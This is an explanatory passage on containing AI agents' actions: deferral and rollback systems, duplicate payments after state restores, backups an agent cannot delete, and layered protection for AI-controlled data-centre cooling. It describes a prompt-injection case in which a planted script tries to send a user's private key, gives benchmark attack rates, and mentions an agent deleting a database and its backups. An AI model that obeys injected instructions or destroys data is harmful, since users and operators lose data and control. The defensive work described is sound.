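Many of the scripts and tools that agents use do not support transactions, but Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues placed at the edge of a virtual machine, can still hold back their effects. Its policy releases, refuses or defers each effect. Deferred file changes go into a separate layer that only the agent can see, so the real folder stays unchanged. Kairos can also hold a request that would change something on an outside service and send a stand-in reply so that the agent can continue. It cannot do this for requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer, so it must decide whether to allow those requests before sending them.

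Waiting helps because later actions may reveal what an earlier one was for. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an agent follows an online guide whose steps include installing a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. The script could be useful or malicious, so Kairos defers the change. At the next save, the script tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the request, and a second language model, which reviews the deferred changes, discards the script. A person could do this review instead.

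Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of simulated attacks, in which text that the agent reads contains malicious instructions.

| Test | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | User's tasks completed under attack, no defence | User's tasks completed under attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: standard tasks | 47.0% | 2.7% | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| AgentDyn: open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% | 55.5% | 37.1% |
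| AutoDojo: attacks that adapt to the defence | 52.4% | 8.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Holding changes back reduces the usefulness of open-ended work, where later steps often depend on earlier ones. Tasks that continued past one held change kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62 per cent. The small delay to each operation matters much less. The reviewing model increased the amount of text the models had to process by 17.7 per cent in ordinary runs and by 33.6 per cent under attack.

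The attack results are evidence for Kairos's decisions but not for the whole system. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected the decision program directly to those tools, without the virtual machine. On a real machine, Kairos detects file operations and network requests but not the names of the tools that caused them, so it has less information for its decisions.

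The policy also mainly checks where the values in a request came from. If a user names the wrong folder and the policy treats the user's instructions as trusted, Kairos will release the deletion unless the company has written a rule against it.

### Undoing changes afterwards

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets changes happen but prepares to undo them. The system saves the files and running programs in the agent's isolated workspace. It cannot save an outside database this way, so it rewrites each request to the database. The new request saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction.

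To roll back, the system restores the old rows in reverse order and then restores the workspace. If the agent raised a price from £10 to £12 and then to £15, undoing the first change first would leave the price at £12 instead of £10. The system refuses any outside request that it has no method for reversing.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, this added 1 to 3 per cent to the time tasks took. Saving a full copy of the workspace at every step added 20 per cent in one set of tasks and 59 per cent in another. But the prototype can undo outside changes only in SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague corrects a price after the agent has changed it, restoring the old row also erases the correction.

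Kairos and Planarian suit different mistakes. Kairos can stop customers from seeing a wrong price, but it cannot reverse a change it has already released. Planarian can reverse the price change the next day, but customers may have ordered at the wrong price by then.

For services other than databases, designers usually rely on compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), recent agent systems have adapted the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, perhaps paying a cancellation fee for each.

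One such system, SagaLLM, has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the job. The model may make the same mistake in the compensation as in the plan, and according to *POLAR*, people can audit the rollback only after it has run. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses to cancel. The system therefore has to record which compensations worked and pass the others to a person.

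*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects on the outside world was rarer still. The survey covers research, so it does not show how many commercial products have an undo function.

### When restoring a saved state repeats a payment

Many agent programs can save the agent's state and return to it after an error. This resets the agent's memory and perhaps its files, but it doesn't undo payments made or emails sent since the save. The agent then has no record of having paid, and may pay again.

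Payment services guard against duplicate payments by asking for a unique reference number with each request and ignoring a second request with the same number. This works for conventional software, which can resend exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may generate a new number. In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent pays Bob $500, crashes before finishing the task, and returns to a state saved before the payment. It then pays again under a new number, and Bob receives $1,000.

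In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a simulated bank, all 10 runs that restored a saved state made a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The tests used one model and always saved the state just before the payment, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often it does in practice. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

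Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a single-use approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's records, the agent deletes them, and somebody then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent again holds an approval that looks unused. To prevent reuse, the service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of used ones. In the tests, a service with such a list rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

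Zheng and colleagues address this by keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the agent restores. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded reply instead of repeating the action. If it differs, for example in the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The system also warns the agent when it tries to use a spent approval.

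They have not yet built or tested this remedy, and the comparison could be difficult. Two payments of $500 to Bob might be duplicates, or they might settle separate invoices.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe if there is evidence that the first attempt never took effect, if repeating the action changes nothing, or if the service removes duplicates. A company can often meet the last condition by having ordinary code derive the payment's reference number from the invoice number. The bank would then recognise a second payment for invoice 1043 as a duplicate, however the model phrased the request. Invoices paid in instalments would need the instalment number in the reference as well.

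### Backups an agent cannot delete

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the same agent cannot destroy it, and the deletion at PocketOS also removed the backups stored with the database. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2024, is about criminals who destroy backups before demanding a ransom. An agent with an administrator's credentials can do the same damage by accident, so most of the advice applies to agents too:

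- Separate credentials: no account that the customer uses, whether for a person or a program, can delete or alter a backup. An exceptional request needs approval through a separate channel agreed in advance.
- Delayed deletion: a deleted backup disappears from view but stays recoverable for a fixed period. The service also sends an alert, since a delay is useless if nobody notices the deletion before it ends.
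- Unalterable copies: the service refuses every request to change or delete a copy until the end of a period set in advance.
- Tested restoration: the owner regularly restores a copy, without disturbing the live system, to check that it works.

NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of a fixed number. If a company keeps only the latest ten copies, an agent that damages the database and then runs the backup script ten times will replace every good copy. If the company keeps every copy for 30 days, the new backups don't displace the good ones. An agent can also make a backup unreadable by deleting its decryption key, so the key needs the same protection.

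A live replica is a second database that copies every change from the first. It helps when a machine fails, but it can't replace a backup because it will also copy an agent's deletion within seconds.

Delayed deletion can conflict with privacy, because a customer who asks a company to erase personal data expects it to be erased. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its book on running reliable services, gives 15 to 60 days as common delays. Most hijacked accounts and data problems at Google are discovered within 60 days, so the company sees little reason to wait longer.

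The same chapter recommends testing the whole restoration, because a backup may be empty, the company may lack the machines to load it, or the process may depend on a storage site that is closed at night. When Gmail lost a significant amount of users' data in February 2011, Google restored it from tape. Engineers had rehearsed similar losses many times, so they could estimate how long the work would take, and they recovered more than 99 per cent of the data within that time.

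### Recovery point and recovery time

*Data Integrity*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, gives two measures of how good a recovery plan is: how much data the owner can lose in a failure and how long it takes to get the data back online. Engineers call the targets for these the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

Suppose a shop takes 60 orders an hour. It starts a backup of its database every hour on the hour. Each backup takes ten minutes, and restoring the whole database takes four hours. An agent deletes the database at 14:50, and staff start restoring it at 15:05.

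- Recovery point: the newest copy shows the database at 14:00, so the shop loses 50 minutes of data, or about 50 orders.
- Recovery time: the service returns at 19:05, after 4 hours and 15 minutes. About 255 more orders would normally have arrived during that time.

A deletion at 14:09 would have lost more data, 69 minutes' worth, because the 14:00 copy would have been unfinished and the shop would have had to use the one from 13:00. Hourly copies therefore do not quite guarantee a recovery point of one hour. If restoration takes four hours, the recovery time can be longer, because people first have to notice the loss and decide what to do.

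Copying every ten minutes would reduce the number of lost orders but would not get the shop running again any sooner. To recover faster, it would need faster storage, a smaller database or a copy already loaded on a spare machine. Restoration takes longer as the database grows, so the shop should time its test restores and not rely on last year's figure.

### Damage found after the good copies have expired

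Staff notice a missing database within minutes, but a few wrong numbers in an old invoice can go unnoticed for months. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved minor corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

Language models can cause this kind of damage when they edit documents. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave 19 models pairs of opposite tasks, such as splitting a ledger into separate files and then merging them again. A perfect model would end with the original document. The best three models had lost or corrupted between 3 and 6 per cent of the content on average after two edits, and about 25 per cent after 20. Simple tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them.

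These figures do not show how much damage agents do in ordinary offices. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, are no longer the latest. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can check their work between edits. Losses on Python code, which has strict rules, averaged less than 1 per cent. The experiment is still good evidence that small errors accumulate when nobody checks between edits.

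Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days, and an agent starts entering some customers' tax numbers wrongly on 1 March. If an accountant notices on 15 April, even the oldest backup, from mid-March, contains wrong numbers. NCSC gives the example of keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year. Under that plan, the company would still have a copy from February, but restoring all of it would wipe out six weeks of legitimate work. To keep that work, the company would have to copy only the affected tax numbers from the February backup into the current data.

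The company therefore needs to keep copies for longer than it is likely to take to detect damage. Suppose it has 100,000 records, and each day staff compare 100 of them, chosen at random, with the original documents. If the agent corrupts 10 records a day, the staff have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within 24 days, while a good daily copy still exists. If it corrupts one record a day, they need 77 days to have the same chance, and by then every daily copy contains some of the damage.

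Automatic checks can cover every record. For files that should never change, a program can store a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, and raise an alarm if recalculating it later gives a different number. This doesn't work for records that people edit legitimately, because any edit, good or bad, changes the checksum. For those records, the program can test rules, such as that every payment belongs to an invoice and that the items on each invoice add up to its total. Gmail's developers run most of their checks daily and expect to detect inconsistencies within 24 hours.

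Such checks use a significant share of Gmail's computing power, and engineers eventually abandon rules that are so strict they raise alarms over harmless changes. Google recommends checking only the rules whose violation would be devastating for users. A wrong tax number in the correct format would pass most automatic rules, so the company would still need to compare samples with the original documents.

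When somebody finds a wrong record, an audit log can help them find the others. For each change, it should record the time, the agent and model version, the ticket, and the old and new values. If the faulty tax numbers all came from one version of the agent, staff can list every record that version changed and restore the old values where nobody has edited them since. The agent must be able to add entries to the log but not alter or delete them. The old values may include personal data, so the log also needs access limits and a deletion date. The company should keep entries for longer than it expects to take to discover an error.

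## Protecting physical equipment and infrastructure

A burst pipe or seized pump cannot be restored from a backup the way a deleted database can. When an AI system acts on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, most of the protection therefore has to work before damage occurs. It also has to work quickly, because a machine keeps heating up or filling while its controller waits for a response. Stopping equipment can be dangerous too. If an agent switches off the cooling pumps in a data centre, the servers keep producing heat, so the safe response to a fault is usually to keep the cooling water circulating.

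### From a command to a valve

Suppose an AI system sets the flow of chilled water through a server hall every five minutes. With invented figures, the servers give off 1,000 kW of heat and the water enters at 10°C. It takes 4.19 kJ to warm a litre of water by 1°C, so the water leaves at

return temperature = 10 + 1,000 / (4.19 × flow in litres per second)

At 40 litres a second, it leaves at 16°C. A pump's power is roughly proportional to the cube of the flow, so halving the flow would save almost 90 per cent of the pumping energy. The AI system therefore requests 20 litres a second. Five layers of protection can prevent this request from causing damage.

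| Layer | Rule | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | Flow between 15 and 45 litres a second | Allows 20 |
| Rate limit | Change of at most 4 litres a second every five minutes | Reduces the first step to 36 |
| Model of the plant | Predicted return temperature, plus a 0.4°C margin, no higher than 18°C | Allows 36 and then 32, but rejects 28 |
| Independent controller | Takes over and restores full flow if the measured return temperature passes 19°C | Not needed if the model is right |
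| Protection system | Shuts down the servers at 24°C but leaves the pumps running; a relief valve opens at 8 bar | Not needed |

Without the model, the requested flow would still reach 20 litres a second in five permitted steps, and the water would leave at about 22°C. With the model, the flow settles at 32 litres a second, which saves about half of the pumping energy.

The model can be wrong, however. If the sensor that measures the servers' heat reads a fifth too low, the model will accept a flow of 26 litres a second because it predicts a return temperature of 17.3°C, when the actual temperature will be 19.2°C. The independent controller will catch this error only if it has its own thermometer. Like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture described earlier, it also has to take over while it can still prevent the damage.

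Rate limits matter most for pressure. If water is moving at 2 metres a second through a 300-metre pipe and a valve closes almost instantly, the pressure jumps by about 24 bar, enough to burst many pipes. If the flow slows evenly over 30 seconds, the pressure rises by only about 0.2 bar. A range limit would allow both closures, because the valve starts and finishes in the same permitted positions. A valve motor geared to take 30 seconds to close the valve is safer than a limit in the AI system's software, because no command can make the valve close faster.

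Delays can use up the remaining margin. If the loop holds 10,000 litres and the chillers fail, the water warms by about 1.4°C a minute. Staff and controllers have about five and a half minutes before the return temperature reaches 24°C at the original flow, and about four and a half at the energy-saving flow. The interval between the AI system's decisions is longer than four and a half minutes, so the independent controller has to check the temperature every few seconds.

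The AI system must have no way to change the protection system's thresholds, sensors or software. A spring-loaded relief valve meets this condition because it has no network connection. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes guidance on using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

### DeepMind's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and applied it themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly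 in several data centres.

Every five minutes, Google's AI system read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and discarded low-confidence actions. Software in the cloud then checked the chosen actions against safety limits that the operators had written, and the data centre's control system checked them against its own limits. The second check protects against a fault in the cloud software, but neither can catch a hazard missing from both sets of limits. Operators could return to the ordinary automatic rules at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, which gave up some possible savings.

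Gasparik and colleagues report that energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. They attribute the rise to more data, but some of the increase may have come from the season, because the comparison was with a historical baseline and one operator praised how the system exploited cold winter weather.

Later trials in commercial buildings used a better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system on the chillers at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI system and the ordinary rules controlled the chillers on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand, and found energy savings of 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the other building. They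 believe an average plant would save more, because engineers had already tuned the ordinary rules at these sites. But savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity, and the trials took place mostly between seasons.

The system had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could always obey the first kind by refusing to send a forbidden command. For the second kind, ten neural networks predicted the result of each possible action, and the system rejected an action if

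average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

If the water must not exceed 45°F, an average prediction of 44.6°F passes when the networks' predictions differ by 0.3°F but fails when they differ by 0.6°F. The system therefore requires a wider margin when the predictions differ more, but ten networks trained on the same faulty readings can give similar predictions that are all wrong. In practice, the system stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did.

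The limits were difficult to write because the building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. When that happened, or when the system broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, control returned automatically to the ordinary rules.

Luo and colleagues also describe how an AI system's adaptation to mismatched thermometers could become dangerous. The thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the system learned to set a chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. If a technician then corrected the chillers' thermometers, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the system adjusted. Maintenance staff therefore need to tell whoever runs the AI system before they recalibrate a sensor, just as they would before replacing a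 pump.

### Later systems

Direct control has since spread to other companies. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a system that has set the airflow in a pilot region since 2021. The system cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. Meta trained it in a physics simulator, because learning by trial and error in a working data centre could overheat the servers. The building's limits on temperature and humidity stayed fixed, so the AI system controlled only how much air the fans supplied.

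Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on past records from a commercial data centre in China. The operator let it control 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, and eventually all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, it stayed within the temperature limits and reduced the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 per cent. That ratio excludes the chillers, and the system saved energy partly by slowing the fans and letting in slightly more cold water, which could have made the chillers use more energy. The saving equalled about 1 per cent of the servers' electricity use.

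The newest cooling systems respond before temperature sensors detect extra heat. Phaidra (2026), a company led by a former head of DeepMind's energy team, reports that ordinary controllers for liquid-cooled AI chips react three to five minutes late. Its system monitors the chips' power use and responds in under 10 seconds. In tests on working clusters, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent. These are the company's own figures, but the method is plausible because power use rises before the coolant warms.

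Phaidra suggests that data centres using AI control could run their coolant warmer and spend less on chilling. This would save energy but use up the margin that protects the chips if the AI system fails. Suppose the coolant must not exceed 45°C, and a sudden load makes it rise 5°C above its target under ordinary control but only 1°C under AI control. With AI control, the operator could set the target at 44°C. If the AI system then failed, the next sudden load would take the coolant to 49°C under ordinary control. To prevent this, the ordinary controller would have to lower the coolant temperature or limit the chips' workload as soon as it took over.

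### Wear that builds up slowly

A command can pass every check and still shorten a machine's life if the AI system repeats it too often. Starting a large compressor strains its motor, and a system that makes decisions every five minutes might switch chillers on and off frequently. Luo and colleagues therefore limited this switching to once every two hours. They also used hand-written rules, instead of the learned model, to set how many chillers ran. The AI system did not control the order in which chillers started, because balancing their running hours requires planning weeks ahead.

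Requiring two hours between starts still allows a compressor to start 12 times a day. If it can survive 40,000 starts (an invented figure), it will last about 55 years at two starts a day but only nine at 12. The system therefore needs a limit on total starts, such as 100 a month, as well as a limit on each command. When the compressor reaches that total, the system should leave it running, since refusing to restart it could cause overheating.

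Valves and fans wear through movement as well as starts. Engineers can measure this by adding up the size of every change:

total travel = the sum over time of |new position − old position|

A valve that switches between 40 and 45 per cent open every five minutes travels the equivalent of 14 full strokes a day, although its average position never changes. Ignoring requests for changes of 5 points or less would stop this movement but make temperature control less precise.

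In Zhan and colleagues' trials, the AI system adjusted its fans continually, whereas the old controller held several of them almost constant for long periods. But the old controller also made a short burst of drastic changes and the AI system did not, so it is unclear which was harder on the equipment. The trials lasted two thousand hours, less than three months, which is too short to show whether the fans will fail earlier. An operator could compare vibration, motor current and repairs on AI-controlled machines with those on similar machines under ordinary control, and should subtract any extra repair costs from the energy savings.

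### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published with seven other agencies in December 2025. It is not binding. The agencies say that companies typically use predictive models close to the machines, and large language models in business systems on data exported from the plant. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions.

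CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the plant push out the readings an AI system needs, ideally over a one-way link, and give the system no permanent access to the plant's network. That way, an intruder who takes over the AI system cannot use it to reach the machines. This works well for monitoring and advice, but direct control from the cloud, as at Google, needs a connection back into that network. A company that wants direct control could instead run the model on site, or build a gateway that accepts only a few numerical settings within fixed ranges.

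The agencies ask for a way to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger the return. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. Their remedies include training, written procedures, and checking the AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate thermometer or the sound of a machine. Regular shifts without AI would also help, and would let a company measure the savings from AI, as Luo and colleagues did by alternating days. But if conventional automation runs everything on those shifts, staff will still need separate practice at manual control.

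Many plants already have little capacity to operate manually. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Reverting to manual operation is therefore often a poor plan for a long failure, though the survey is not evidence that AI caused this weakness.

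In April 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the guidance recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems. In the same month, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the US standards institute NIST's plans for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including operational technology (OT).

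### Advice or direct control

If an AI system only advises the operator, an operator who knows that technicians are working on a pump can reject a recommendation to start it. Operators also practise making decisions, and a mistake takes longer to affect the machine. These benefits depend on the operator checking the advice, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight. Those with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without one. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted them. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated process-control system. Participants often failed to check an automated aid's diagnoses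 fully, and some followed a false one. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked more carefully.

These were small laboratory studies, and experienced plant operators may do better. But operators at work also have less reason to expect an error and more recommendations to approve. The same limits should therefore apply to advice as to direct commands. In the example, the plant model should reject a flow of 20 litres a second even if an operator approves it.

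Direct control is most justified when decisions are frequent, small and easy to correct. Google's operators found it laborious to apply recommendations by hand, and nobody could approve each of Phaidra's adjustments within 10 seconds. In such systems, people can set the limits and review the results. Advice is better for rare actions with serious consequences, such as restarting a turbine after a fault or opening a dam's gates, because the operator has time to think and the AI system has few past examples to learn from.

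A company can also move from one to the other in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for controlling liquid cooling, includes a plan for running a trained system in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and logs its decisions without sending them to the equipment. This can reveal absurd or forbidden commands without risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the system's decisions, because the logged temperatures result from the existing controller's decisions. The company therefore still needs a limited live trial, such as the one on the four air-cooling units in China, with the independent controller and the protection system already in place.
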